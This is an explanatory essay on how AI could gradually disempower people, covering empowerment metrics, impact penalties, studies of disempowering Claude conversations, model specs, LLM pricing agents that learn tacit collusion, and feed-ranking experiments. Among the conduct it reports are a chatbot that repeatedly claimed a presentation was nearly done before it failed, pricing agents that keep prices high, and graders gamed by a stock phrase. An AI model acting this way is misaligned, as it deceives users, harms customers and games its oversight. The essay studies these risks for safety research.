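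As a remedy, an appendix to the paper suggests making the AI plan as though it might break down at any step. The AI would then have a reason to preserve people's ability to manage without it, because any power of theirs that relied on its help might vanish. This seems to be a necessary part of the design if the aim is to prevent gradual disempowerment.

Other predictions are unproven. The AI would probably follow social norms and divide resources fairly evenly, and it might teach people useful skills. But it might also give people false beliefs about one another if the truth would make it harder for them to cooperate. It could gain more power than the people it was helping, for example by making discoveries that only it could understand. P contains no term for the AI's own power, so P can rise while people's share of all power shrinks, which is relative disempowerment. A penalty on the AI's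 power would address that problem, so there is a case for using it alongside P.

The 2026 paper reports no experiments with people or large AI systems and leaves empirical validation to a companion paper. For now, the evidence consists of proofs about toy models, which show what follows from the formulas rather than how a trained system would behave.

### Unlabelled buttons

David Krueger, a co-author of Kulveit's paper on gradual disempowerment, has pointed out that a remote control for the universe gives you little power if you don't know what its buttons do. The older measure of empowerment doesn't account for this. Under that measure, a remote with 1,024 buttons that each produce a different result gives its owner 10 bits of empowerment, whether or not the owner understands it.

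The newer measure does better because it accounts for what the owner knows. An owner who knows what every button does can attain any of the 1,024 results, which gives I = 10. If the owner has to guess, the chance of attaining any particular result is 1 in 1,024, which gives I = −10. The AI can therefore raise its score by 20 bits just by labelling the buttons.

However, this works only if the AI knows what the owner understands. The method requires a model of how people would act for each goal they might have. In the 2025 version's model, people sometimes act from habit and otherwise tend to choose better actions, though not always the best ones. They also expect the AI to do the worst thing its promises allow. Heitzig and Potham say they included this last assumption to encourage the AI to make promises, not because it is realistic.

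Errors in the model could be hard to detect. Suppose the town lets residents appeal against the AI's planning decisions by filling in a forty-page form. A model based on how lawyers behave would count the appeal as a real option for everybody. The AI would then have no reason to simplify the form, and the residents' measured power would stay high although hardly any of them could manage to appeal. The 2026 paper warns of this kind of "wishful thinking", particularly in the model of human behaviour.

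The objective may also conflict with what people ask for. The AI doesn't know or estimate anyone's actual goals, so it gives weight to options that a person has no interest in. A clerk who is tired of planning disputes and wants to hand them over for good would give up many possible futures, so the AI might keep asking for confirmation. In the paper's model of a single person, it eventually obeys. With more people involved, it could refuse because the residents would lose more than the clerk gained. Refusing may be right, but the AI would then be making the decision instead of the people whose power it is meant to preserve.

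The 2026 paper describes a compromise in which the AI gradually learns which goals people have and gives those more weight. This would make it more helpful and less likely to override anyone, but it would also bring back the original problem. The more closely the AI follows people's present wishes, the more readily it will accept a handover they want now and may regret later.

### Power that people have only as a group

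A formula that starts with individuals can miss almost all of people's collective influence. Suppose 10,001 residents elect either Alice or Bob as mayor, and the only goals considered are that Alice wins and that Bob wins. The 2026 paper calculates each person's capability by averaging over all the goals that other people might have, so suppose each of the other residents is equally likely to vote either way. One resident's vote then decides the election only if the other 10,000 are tied, which has a probability of about 0.8 per cent. Each resident therefore has a 50.4 per cent chance of getting the mayor they want, whichever candidate that is. This gives I = log₂(2 × 0.504²), or about −0.98 bits.

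Now suppose an AI abolishes the election and appoints the mayor by tossing a coin. Each chance falls to 50 per cent and I falls to −1. Every resident loses about 0.02 bits and, with ξ = 1, P falls by the same small amount, even though there are 10,001 residents. But if we treat the residents as a single group that can agree on a candidate, the group could have been sure of electing either one before the change, which gives it 1 bit. The coin toss lowers the group to −1 as well, a loss of 2 bits, which is about ninety times the loss on the individual measure.

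The example is deliberately extreme, and losing the vote would affect many other goals residents might have. Still, elections, strikes and boycotts work because many people act together, so an AI that protected only individual power might have little reason to preserve them.

In a footnote, the 2026 paper suggests calculating collective power for groups as well as individuals. Thirty people can form more than a billion different groups, so a designer couldn't include every group even in a small town. Someone would have to decide which ones count. Voters and trade unions seem obvious candidates, but a cartel of landlords is also a group whose members can achieve more together than alone, and a measure that protected its power would harm their tenants.

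## Can a measure tell harmful displacement from help without a view of what people value?

A designer has to make a moral judgment to protect voters but not a cartel of landlords. Impact penalties attracted researchers largely because they seemed to make such judgments unnecessary. A value-laden measure of impact relies on a view of what people care about, while a value-neutral measure does not. Relative reachability is value-neutral if it weights every state equally, and attainable utility preservation is value-neutral if its auxiliary goals are random. If a neutral measure worked, designers could build a safe and powerful AI and leave the long argument about human values for later.

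### The trouble with counting everything

Krakovna came to doubt that a measure could be both useful and value-neutral. Two states of the world differ mostly in things nobody cares about, such as heat, air currents and the positions of molecules, and a measure that weights all differences equally will mostly count those. Suppose a room is described by a million features of the air and one vase. A robot that goes straight across breaks the vase and disturbs 200,000 features of the air, while a careful robot that goes round the vase disturbs 300,000. The careful robot therefore scores 50 per cent higher on impact.

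Which details a designer should blur in a robot's perception depends on what matters to people. A designer could blur it so that the robot, like a person, can't tell one arrangement of air from another. But people can't see some poisonous gases either, and a safe robot should notice those.

Turner replied that this criticism doesn't apply to attainable utility preservation, because almost any auxiliary goal, however absurd, is easier to pursue with more power. This is a good reply when the danger is an agent gaining power. It doesn't help in the office with ten weak agents, where the clerks lost their say although no agent gained much power.

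In Krakovna's view, an impact measure need not be value-neutral, only easier to build than a full account of human values. One existing method infers what people want from the state of the world when the agent starts. An intact vase in the middle of a busy room suggests that people have been walking round it, so the agent can learn to do the same without asking anyone. A designer could also choose auxiliary goals that cover a broad sample of what people care about and hope that these goals protect the rest.

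Inferring preferences from the state of the world seems reasonable for vases but less so for delegated work, because that state is good evidence of what people prefer only where they had an alternative. Before any work was handed over, an agent in a town's permit office would find a clerk at every desk. It might infer that people want clerks there, even though the town employed them only because no machine could do the job.

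Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, has raised a more basic doubt about whether the size of a change can distinguish the future people want from the one they fear. People want AI to help them negotiate agreements and improve their institutions, which would change the world a great deal. If people slowly lost track of what was happening, the world might change no more than that.

### A tax return and a ballot

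Suppose a resident asks an AI to add up the figures on a tax return and to decide how to vote for mayor. Physically, the tax return is the larger job, with perhaps 400 entries compared with one mark on a ballot. A measure that counts the kinds of work the resident no longer does would score each handover as 1. Yet most people would surely consider handing over the vote more serious.

A subtler neutral measure could track how far the result depends on what the resident wants. The correct total is the same whatever the resident wants, so the resident loses no influence by handing over the sums. This explains rather well why calculators seem harmless. A choice between Alice and Bob for mayor carries up to 1 bit of information about the resident's wishes, and the resident loses that much influence if the AI chooses without asking. But a choice among four wallpapers carries up to 2 bits, so letting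 an AI pick the wallpaper could count as twice as serious as letting it pick the mayor. To correct this, somebody has to say that government matters more than wallpaper. Heitzig and Potham's metric has a similar difficulty, since it deliberately ignores which goals people have.

Telling harmful displacement from help requires a judgment about which decisions people should keep, and people disagree about this. Some parents would gladly let an AI choose their child's school, while others would never allow it. The measure must also reflect a view of whose influence counts. For example, a clerk who can refuse an unfair order can also hold up an application from a trader the clerk dislikes. Automation removes both powers, and a neutral measure would count them as equal losses even though losing the second helps the trader.

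Consent doesn't make these judgments unnecessary, because it can settle at most the part of a loss that falls on the person who gives it. Suppose 6,000 of the town's 10,001 voters agree, as the resident did, to let the AI vote for them, and it gives all their votes to one candidate. The AI has then chosen the mayor for everybody, including the 4,001 who never agreed to this. In the permit office, the manager consents to the handover, but the clerk and the applicants may not hear of it until afterwards.

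### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

Sharma and colleagues made the first large-scale attempt to apply a value-laden measure to real AI use, in a study of Claude conversations. They count people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs, value judgments or actions are distorted.

Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might lead this person to believe that the forest is degraded scrubland, which is reality distortion. It might press a person who cares about the forest into ranking economic needs above it, which is value judgment distortion. Or a person short of time might ask the AI to write a public comment and send it even though it misstates their position, which is action distortion. The definition uses each person's own values as the standard, so applying it requires a view of what it means to think and act for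 oneself, but not a view of what is good, such as whether the forest should stand. This seems like a promising compromise, and it meets Krakovna's requirement, since the researchers could write most of the definition in a table.

The table has four levels for each distortion. For actions, "none" covers help with technical or low-stakes tasks, and "mild" covers someone who asks whether to send a message now. "Moderate" means regularly handing over significant decisions, and "severe" means handing over many decisions in several areas of life. One version of Claude screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger version rated the rest. More than 95 per cent of the stronger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test, because with only four levels, a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level on every case except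 the severe ones.

The 1.5 million conversations came from one week in December 2025. Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its summary of the study:

| Potential distortion | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

These are rates of potential harm. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets sending a message may never return to tell the AI.

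Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle (nearer 9.5 in Anthropic's chart), about 5 per cent of those about health or about society and culture, and under 1 per cent of those about software. It was more common when users seemed vulnerable, dependent on the AI or emotionally attached to it.

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025. Personal topics became more common over the year, but that can't fully explain the rise, because the rate also rose within those topics. The mix of people who leave ratings may also have changed. As models make fewer simple mistakes, for example, users report fewer of them, so other conversations make up a larger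 share of the sample. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any one cause.

Users rated potentially disempowering conversations highly overall, but approval fell below average where they showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values. Users who had adopted false beliefs continued to approve. Regret may therefore be a fair guide to a badly judged message, but it can't alert people to their own delusions.

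Ratings like these matter because developers use people's preferences to train a preference model, which then scores an AI's answers during further training. Sharma and colleagues tested one such model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, sampled 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. The share of disempowering answers changed little when the model had more answers to choose from. This supports Mitelut and colleagues, who wanted a separate term for lost agency because approval would not capture it.

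But a penalty based on this measure could easily go wrong. The AI grader sometimes passed one answer and failed another that gave identical advice, because the first added a phrase such as "but you know best". An agent trained against this grader could learn to add the phrase and change nothing else.

The measure also captures little of what happens in the permit office. The scale for actions might flag the handover, because the manager regularly delegates significant decisions. But the manager understands what the agent does, wants the savings and acts accordingly, so the manager is not disempowered by the study's definition. The clerks and residents take no part in the manager's conversations with the AI, so the ratings don't cover their loss. Potential distortion was also rarest in conversations about software, where people hand over a great deal of paid work. Sharma and colleagues accept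 that the process Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen with or without distortions of this kind. But they suggest the two could be connected, because teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone while producing work that doesn't express the values of anyone on the team. Examining conversations one at a time can't show whether this is happening.

### Feeling capable

Interviews can cover a longer period than a single conversation. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore, nearly all of them daily chatbot users. The researchers, several of whom work for Google, collected video diaries and interviewed people at home or at work between April and June 2025.

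People most often reported a stronger sense of being able to shape their own lives. Rhonda, who owns a small business, asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It told her several times that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the presentation herself and kept using the chatbot, which she felt had taken her from fulfilling 60 per cent of her potential to more than 80. Others also dismissed serious errors if they felt that AI had made them more capable overall.

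Some of these gains were clearly real. A man who didn't know the name of a door part sent a chatbot a photograph and fixed his door. Others are harder to judge. Charmaine, in Singapore, credited AI with her higher pay and colleagues' respect, but we can't tell from an interview what would have happened without it. Some participants also worried about their abilities. Travis, for example, told himself he was "getting dumb" when he caught himself about to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum.

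Far fewer people felt better able to deal with large systems, and those who did mostly meant that they could find their way through them, for example by working out whether a clinician was suitable for their child. They generally did not feel more able to influence the labour market, the government or the technology itself. Elsa, a German actor and care worker, described feeling powerless about what AI would do to society. Researchers who asked people only whether AI had made them more capable could therefore record steady progress while those people's collective influence shrank. The sample is small and made up of unusually keen users, so it can't be used to estimate how common this combination is.

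A larger body of evidence comes from three projects in which Anthropic let outside researchers study its users, each covering about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). A Stanford laboratory found that people handed over consequential tasks, meaning those that affect others or are hard to undo, in more than half of the conversations it studied. In nearly three-quarters, people set the direction and Claude assisted, so roughly a quarter or more of the conversations must have involved both. This is some reassurance that people can delegate important work without giving up control of it. But the people who directed the work varied in how well they understood the result, and a manager who can't follow a planning decision has only limited control over it.

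The researchers never saw the conversations. Claude answered their questions about each one and wrote the descriptions of the resulting categories. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if a question asks for a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however small. Sharma and colleagues largely avoided this by including the level "none". The outside projects also left out Anthropic's business customers, so they would not cover an AI agent in a town office. Figures on how many firms have adopted AI can't replace this missing data, because they don't show who still makes the decisions.

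### One rule for every copy

AI companies already write some of these value judgments into the rules for their models. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, including human agency, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI also added a default on supporting agency and expanded its guidance on side effects.

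Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that OpenAI moved the rule on controlling side effects from the root level, which users can't override, to the user level, which they can. This may matter little in practice, since users could already permit many side effects. But the move fits a pattern throughout the literature on impact penalties, where a change stops counting as a side effect once somebody has asked for it.

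OpenAI leaves so much to users because it doesn't want a model to replace people's judgment with its own. In the Spec, it warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" or what society should choose. In an earlier explanation, from March 2026, OpenAI wrote that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and not one it wants its models to pursue by themselves, because OpenAI would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Under these rules, an agent in the permit office could point out that the clerks will get out of practice, but it should then do what the manager decides.

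Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as asking for code without wanting to learn how to write it. It also wants Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Such refusals could restore part of the check that a society loses when it no longer needs clerks and soldiers who can refuse. They wouldn't stop a manager from automating a permit desk, because that is legitimate.

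Such a rule has one great advantage over a per-agent penalty because it applies to every copy of a model at once. Suppose agents built on the same model work in ten thousand offices, each with 1,000 applications a month, and the developer's default leaves every tenth application to a clerk. People then decide a million applications a month. The developer can choose the rule based on that total, without working out how much of the loss any one agent causes. If nine in ten managers switch the default off, people decide only 100,000.

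A mistake in the rule also affects every copy. If the developer protects the wrong decisions, it does so in all ten thousand towns, and none of their residents elected the developer. A written rule does not guarantee that a model will follow it, either. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and Anthropic's summary of the study by Sharma and colleagues describes people voluntarily giving up their agency, with Claude "obliging rather than redirecting".

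### The objection from paternalism

An AI that resists a handover for the sake of the person who asked for it treats an adult as unable to judge their own interests. Interviews by Beacock and colleagues give this objection some support. The people who felt they had gained most from AI were often those with the least stable lives. Angela, who had recently lost a parent and felt estranged from her family and friends, relied on a chatbot for advice about grief, food, work and love. She credited it with helping her leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. If the chatbot had held back its advice to make her more independent, she would have had few people to ask. Sharma and colleagues likewise hold that an AI that substitutes its own values for the user's risks disempowering that user, however good its intentions.

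One reply is that an AI can help people reflect without refusing them anything. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the user may later regret sending. The model can mention this and still leave the decision to the user. This is hardly paternalism. But constant reminders would become tiresome, and a busy manager would soon learn to click past them. Users may also resent them. In early results from an Oxford laboratory, people tended to push back in conversations where Claude refused or disagreed.

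A defender of firmer rules could say that the AI prevents only what the person would later regret. But the AI would have to predict that regret, and OpenAI tells its models not to treat such a prediction as a decision the user has already made. This seems right for an email, which one can usually follow with an apology, but less obviously right for a handover that nobody can undo. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill opposed most interference with people for their own good, but denied that anyone should be free to sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give it up. Few handovers to AI resemble that. Mill's argument could still support a rule that kept handovers reversible, and such a rule would let people delegate almost anything for as long as they wanted.

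The charge of paternalism is weaker when other people bear the loss. Many countries forbid citizens to sell their votes, mainly to protect everyone else who has to live with the result. The same reasoning could justify limits on what a planning officer hands over to an AI, however willing the officer is. But it does not show that an AI company should set those limits. A town council could decide which permits need a person's judgment, and residents who disagreed could vote for a different council.

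## What do pricing software and recommendation feeds show about drift from narrow systems?

The permit office is an invented example, but companies already let narrow software decide, on a very large scale, what to charge for goods and which posts to show people. Each program does a limited job for its owner. Critics argue that together these programs have raised prices across whole markets and made whole populations more hostile. The evidence is considerably stronger for the effect on prices than for the effect on hostility.

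### High prices without an agreement

Suppose two neighbouring petrol stations each earn 10 a day at a high price. If one cuts its price, it takes customers from the other and earns 15 that day. The other then cuts its price too, and both earn 6 a day for three days before prices recover. The first station therefore gains 5 at once and loses 4 a day for the next three days. If the discount factor, γ, is 0.95 a day, those losses are worth 10.8 today, so a far-sighted owner leaves the price alone. If γ is 0.35, they are worth only 2.1, and the cut is profitable. Economists call it tacit collusion when firms keep prices high in this way without communicating.

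Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether programs could learn this by trial and error. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of estimates of how much profit each price will bring in the long run. Each program could choose among 15 prices and remembered the last price that each of the two firms had set, so its table had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After every period it updated one of them:

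Q ← (1 − α) · Q + α · (π + γ · max Q′)

Here π is the profit the program has just earned, max Q′ is the highest entry for the situation it now faces, and α sets how fast new experience replaces old. The programs began by choosing prices at random and gradually shifted to choosing the price with the highest entry. They had no prior information about the market and could not communicate.

Calvano and colleagues scored the results on a scale where 0 per cent is the profit firms make in ordinary competition and 100 per cent is the profit a monopolist would make. Over 1,000 sessions, two firms averaged 85 per cent. Three firms averaged 64 per cent and four averaged 56 per cent.

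High prices alone might have meant that the programs had learned badly, so the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period and watched the other. When both had been charging 1.78, the rival typically cut its own price by about 13 per cent, and in most cases prices returned to their old level within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable more than 95 per cent of the time. The programs had learned to respond to a price cut with a price war, as in the petrol example, and then to end it. When the researchers lowered γ to 0.35, the profit score dropped to 16 per cent, which gives some support to the use of short-sighted agents, as Farquhar and others recommend.

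In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel object that Q-learning finds these strategies too slowly to matter to a firm. This is a serious objection, because with typical settings the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle. A shop that changed its prices every hour would wait 97 years, and one that changed them every minute would wait about 590 days. However, prices began to rise well before the programs settled.

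Whether pricing software learns to collude also depends on the market and the algorithm. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven standard learning algorithms in every combination in a market where the goods are identical and the cheaper seller takes every customer. After 10 million periods, prices in 25 of the 28 pairings were close to the competitive price. In Calvano and colleagues' market, the products differ, so a firm that charges slightly more keeps some of its customers.

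### Petrol stations in Germany

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues found in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024) that margins rose at stations that adopted the software, but only if they had local competitors. In towns with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it.

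Nobody publishes a list of which stations use the software, so the researchers had to infer it. Two of them explain the method in an article with the same title, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023). They looked for sudden changes in how many times a day a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to rivals, how it responded to oil prices, and how it responded to the weather. If at least two of these four measures changed within four weeks, they counted the station as an adopter. About a fifth of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the middle of 2017.

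Stations that adopt the software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins. To reduce this problem, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted to predict whether any one station would, assuming that head offices help pay for the software. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15 per cent on average. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40 per cent higher where all the stations had adopted than where none had. For a station that makes 10 cents on a litre, a 40 per cent higher margin would add about 4 cents to the price.

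After stations in such markets adopted the software, they were more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This resembles the punishment in the simulations. Clark and Ershov stress that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any petrol brand or software firm. But if the software merely helped stations understand their customers, a monopolist would have gained too, so the difference between monopolies and competitive markets is still hard to explain that way.

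### Language models that set prices

Language models don't need the long training period, because their general training already covers a good deal about business. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two agents based on GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. In each period, each agent received the last 100 periods of prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its use in the next period. Its instructions were to maximize long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.92.

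Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two instructions. The first told the agent not to take actions that "undermine profitability". The second encouraged risky experiments and said that lower prices usually sell more units. Both led to prices above the competitive level, averaging 1.69 under the second instruction and substantially more under the first. In 2026, they repeated the experiment with the first instruction using GPT-5.2 and found an average price of 1.79.

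To test why the agents kept prices high, the researchers returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Across 3,024 trials, this raised the next price by 0.039 on average, about 5 per cent of the monopolist's markup. The effect is modest, but it shows that what the agents wrote about price wars influenced what they charged. A shopkeeper would be unlikely to learn this by asking ChatGPT, which told the researchers that it would not lead them to collude.

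Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, argue that real markets are too mixed for this to work well. They varied how far ahead each agent looked and whether it could see its rival's past prices. Most of their experiments used a version of the open model DeepSeek-R1, but they repeated some with the more capable GPT-5-mini. These are the average prices relative to the competitive level:

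| Two competing agents | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both far-sighted | +22% | +57% |
| One far-sighted, one short-sighted | +10% | +36% |
| One without its rival's price history | +7% | +42% |
| Both short-sighted | about 0% | −29% |

Differences between agents lowered prices with both models. But even the mixed GPT-5-mini pairs charged more than the most collusive DeepSeek pair, so collusion looks much less fragile with GPT-5-mini. A difference in size between two DeepSeek models hardly lowered prices (still +21 per cent), because the smaller one learned to follow the larger. The number of sellers mattered more. Three far-sighted DeepSeek agents charged 36 per cent above the competitive level, four charged 11 per cent and five charged 3 per cent.

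Fish and colleagues had less success when they tried to make agents short-sighted. When they told agents that profit received sooner is always better than profit received later, the average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 without that sentence. The agents also wrote about price wars more often. A mild remark about timing seems too weak, whereas Keppo and colleagues gave their agents an explicit time horizon.

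How a firm connects the model to the market also matters. Bichler and colleagues found that agents competing against copies of themselves kept prices high if they saw the raw history of both firms' prices and set a price every period. Agents that saw only a summary of past results and chose how often to use each price every 25 periods moved towards the competitive price. A regulator who inspected only the model and its instructions could therefore miss the cause of high prices.

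### Would an impact penalty have detected the higher prices?

The standard impact penalties would not have prevented the higher margins. The relative reachability penalty would be zero, because a station that charges 1.79 can still charge any other price. A higher margin is also not a side effect under Krakovna's definition, since the owner bought the software to increase profits.

A designer could instead penalize changes in the price itself. With a stepwise baseline, an agent that raised its price from 1.47 to 1.79 would be penalized once for the increase but not for keeping the price there, however long customers overpaid. It would be penalized again for lowering the price. This might deter agents from threatening price wars, which would weaken collusion, but it would also discourage the ordinary price cuts that competition depends on.

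Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline, in which nobody switched the agent on, works better here. In a town where both of the two stations have adopted the software, removing either program would remove the whole increase in margins if the German pattern holds, so each agent would register an impact of nearly 40 per cent. In the payroll department, removing one agent changes nothing measurable. A per-agent penalty could therefore have detected the effect in a small market, if its designer had chosen to measure customers' costs. It would still have missed the first station's agent, which made no difference to margins until the rival adopted the software too, unless that agent had predicted the rival's adoption.

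Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested something very close to such a penalty. Two agents based on DeepSeek-V3.1 competed in the market that Fish and colleagues had used, and a simulated regulator changed the profit each one saw:

reported profit = profit − φ · X

X is the firm's accumulated overcharge, and φ is the probability that the regulator detects it, which rises with the average price in the whole market. This has the same form as an impact penalty. Its baseline is fixed at the competitive price, so earlier increases still count, and it depends on the prices of all the firms together.

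Garra compared this with a warning in the agents' instructions that someone was monitoring the market, and with a third seller that set prices at random around the old competitive level. The scores below are for the first of Fish and colleagues' two instructions, on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

| Measure | Average price | Score | Runs above the competitive price |
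|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Penalty | 1.51 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| Third seller | 1.33 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

These results are exploratory, as Garra says, with only one model and seven runs in each row. They are still among the more encouraging evidence for penalties here, because the penalty worked even though the agents never learned the formula. But it depended on a regulator who could see every price and knew the competitive price. Garra could calculate the competitive price from the demand equation, whereas a real regulator would have to estimate it, and the firms would dispute the estimate.

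Plain instructions may sometimes be enough to prevent collusion. When Keppo and colleagues told pairs of far-sighted GPT-5-mini agents not to collude, prices fell from 57 per cent above the competitive level to 29 per cent below it. Garra's warning was much less effective, perhaps because it mentioned monitoring and did not tell the agents what to avoid, or because the models differ. Keppo and colleagues add that firms may have no reason to include such an instruction and that regulators would find it hard to check.

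### Who noticed, and what the law did

German fuel stations must disclose their prices, so drivers could see every price, but they could not see which stations used the software or what margins would have been without it. A team of economists needed several years of price data to find out, and their paper appeared in a journal seven years after the software became widely available. The same study would have been much harder in countries without public price data.

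Even a proven increase might not have been illegal. Clark and Ershov explain that competition law in most countries focuses on communication between firms, and a station that buys software on its own has not communicated with other firms. They discuss having authorities test pricing programs in simulated markets before firms use them, or ban particular pricing rules. Bans suit conventional software, because an inspector can look for the banned rule in the code, but a language model's code contains no such rule.

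The law has been easier to apply where competitors share one supplier. RealPage, an American company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Tenants and others filed more than 20 lawsuits against it in 2022 and 2023, claiming that the software let landlords coordinate on higher rents. Lawyers call such an arrangement hub-and-spoke collusion. The competitors (the spokes) don't need to talk to one another because the supplier (the hub) collects information from all of them and advises each.

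The US Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and announced a proposed settlement in November 2025. Under the settlement, the software would stop using competitors' current nonpublic data to recommend rents, RealPage could train its models on such data only if it was at least a year old, and a court-appointed monitor would check compliance. Keppo and colleagues see their experiment with unequal data as support for this approach. The support is clear for DeepSeek but weaker for GPT-5-mini, which kept most of its price increase.

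Two American states also passed laws in October 2025. California's, which took effect in January 2026, prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and prohibits coercing others into following its recommendations. New York's bars landlords from setting rents with software that gathers data from several landlords and recommends prices to them. Both laws target software that competitors share. They probably wouldn't cover two petrol stations whose separate programs had learned to match each other's prices, which is the case closest to gradual disempowerment because nobody arranged for the prices to match.

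### Feeds that rank by predicted engagement

A social media feed shows a user a few dozen posts out of thousands. To rank them, a model typically predicts how likely the user is to like, share or reply to each post, multiplies each probability by a weight, and adds up the results. Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 10. A holiday photograph with a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. A political insult with a 4 per cent chance of a like and a 3 per cent chance of a reply scores 0.04 + 0.30 = 0.34, so it appears first, even though nobody programmed the system to prefer insults.

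In 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the posts Twitter's algorithm selected for about 800 users with the latest posts from the accounts those users followed. The algorithm's selection contained more anger and more hostility towards the other political side, and users did not prefer the political posts it chose.

Many writers make much stronger claims. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) treats culture as AI's most likely route to disempowering people. It states that feeds have already shown that they can radicalise political discourse, shift election results and erode trust in institutions. As evidence it cites only one work, from 2014, which predates all the large experiments on the question.

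The largest of those experiments was run by academics and Meta on Facebook and Instagram, both owned by Meta, around the 2020 US election. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) studied more than 20,000 people on each platform and moved some of them to a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. Their political knowledge and their polarization, both on issues and in their feelings about the other party, did not change significantly.

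In a study of about 23,000 Facebook users, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) showed some of them about a third less content from politically like-minded sources. The change had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of attitudes, including dislike of the other party and belief in false claims. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2024) studied about 35,000 people and had some of them leave the platforms for the six weeks before the election. The effects on polarization, turnout and belief that the election was legitimate were close to zero. Leaving Facebook may have slightly reduced votes for Donald Trump, but the result did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

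Other experiments did find effects. In a 2018 study, Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks, and an index of their political polarization fell by 0.16 standard deviations. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) for ten days during the 2024 election campaign. A language model identified posts that were hostile to political opponents or to democratic norms. People who saw fewer of these posts felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about 2 points colder. The researchers compare this with roughly three years of change in such feelings in the United States.

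Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Those who switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on some questions, such as which issues to prioritise, where they became about five percentage points more likely to choose those that Republicans emphasise. Their party loyalty and feelings about the other party did not change significantly. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, apparently because people kept following the activist accounts it had led them to.

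These results show that a feed can shift some opinions and feelings slightly within weeks, and that the size of the shift depends on the platform and on which posts the algorithm promotes. They don't support the claim that feeds have radicalised the public or decided elections. The null results from 2020 are also limited, because the ordinary feed in the comparison may have been milder than usual. Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election.

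A more general limit is that these experiments changed the feeds of individuals while everyone else's stayed the same. A person with a chronological feed still reads posts by politicians and journalists who have learned what the algorithm promotes. This design can miss collective effects. If researchers had installed pricing software at only one petrol station in each two-station German town, they would have found no change in margins and might have concluded that the software was harmless. Feeds could have a similar collective effect, but nobody has demonstrated one, and the petrol study is not evidence that it exists.

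### What a penalty would measure in a feed

It isn't obvious what doing nothing means for a feed. A blank screen is useless as a baseline, and the natural alternative is a chronological list. But in 2020 the chronological feed showed people more content from untrustworthy sources and, on Facebook, less uncivil content. Compared with that baseline, Facebook's algorithm reduced one harm and increased another, so the designer would have to decide how much each one matters. A measure that counted both changes as deviations would penalize the algorithm for showing people less content from untrustworthy sources.

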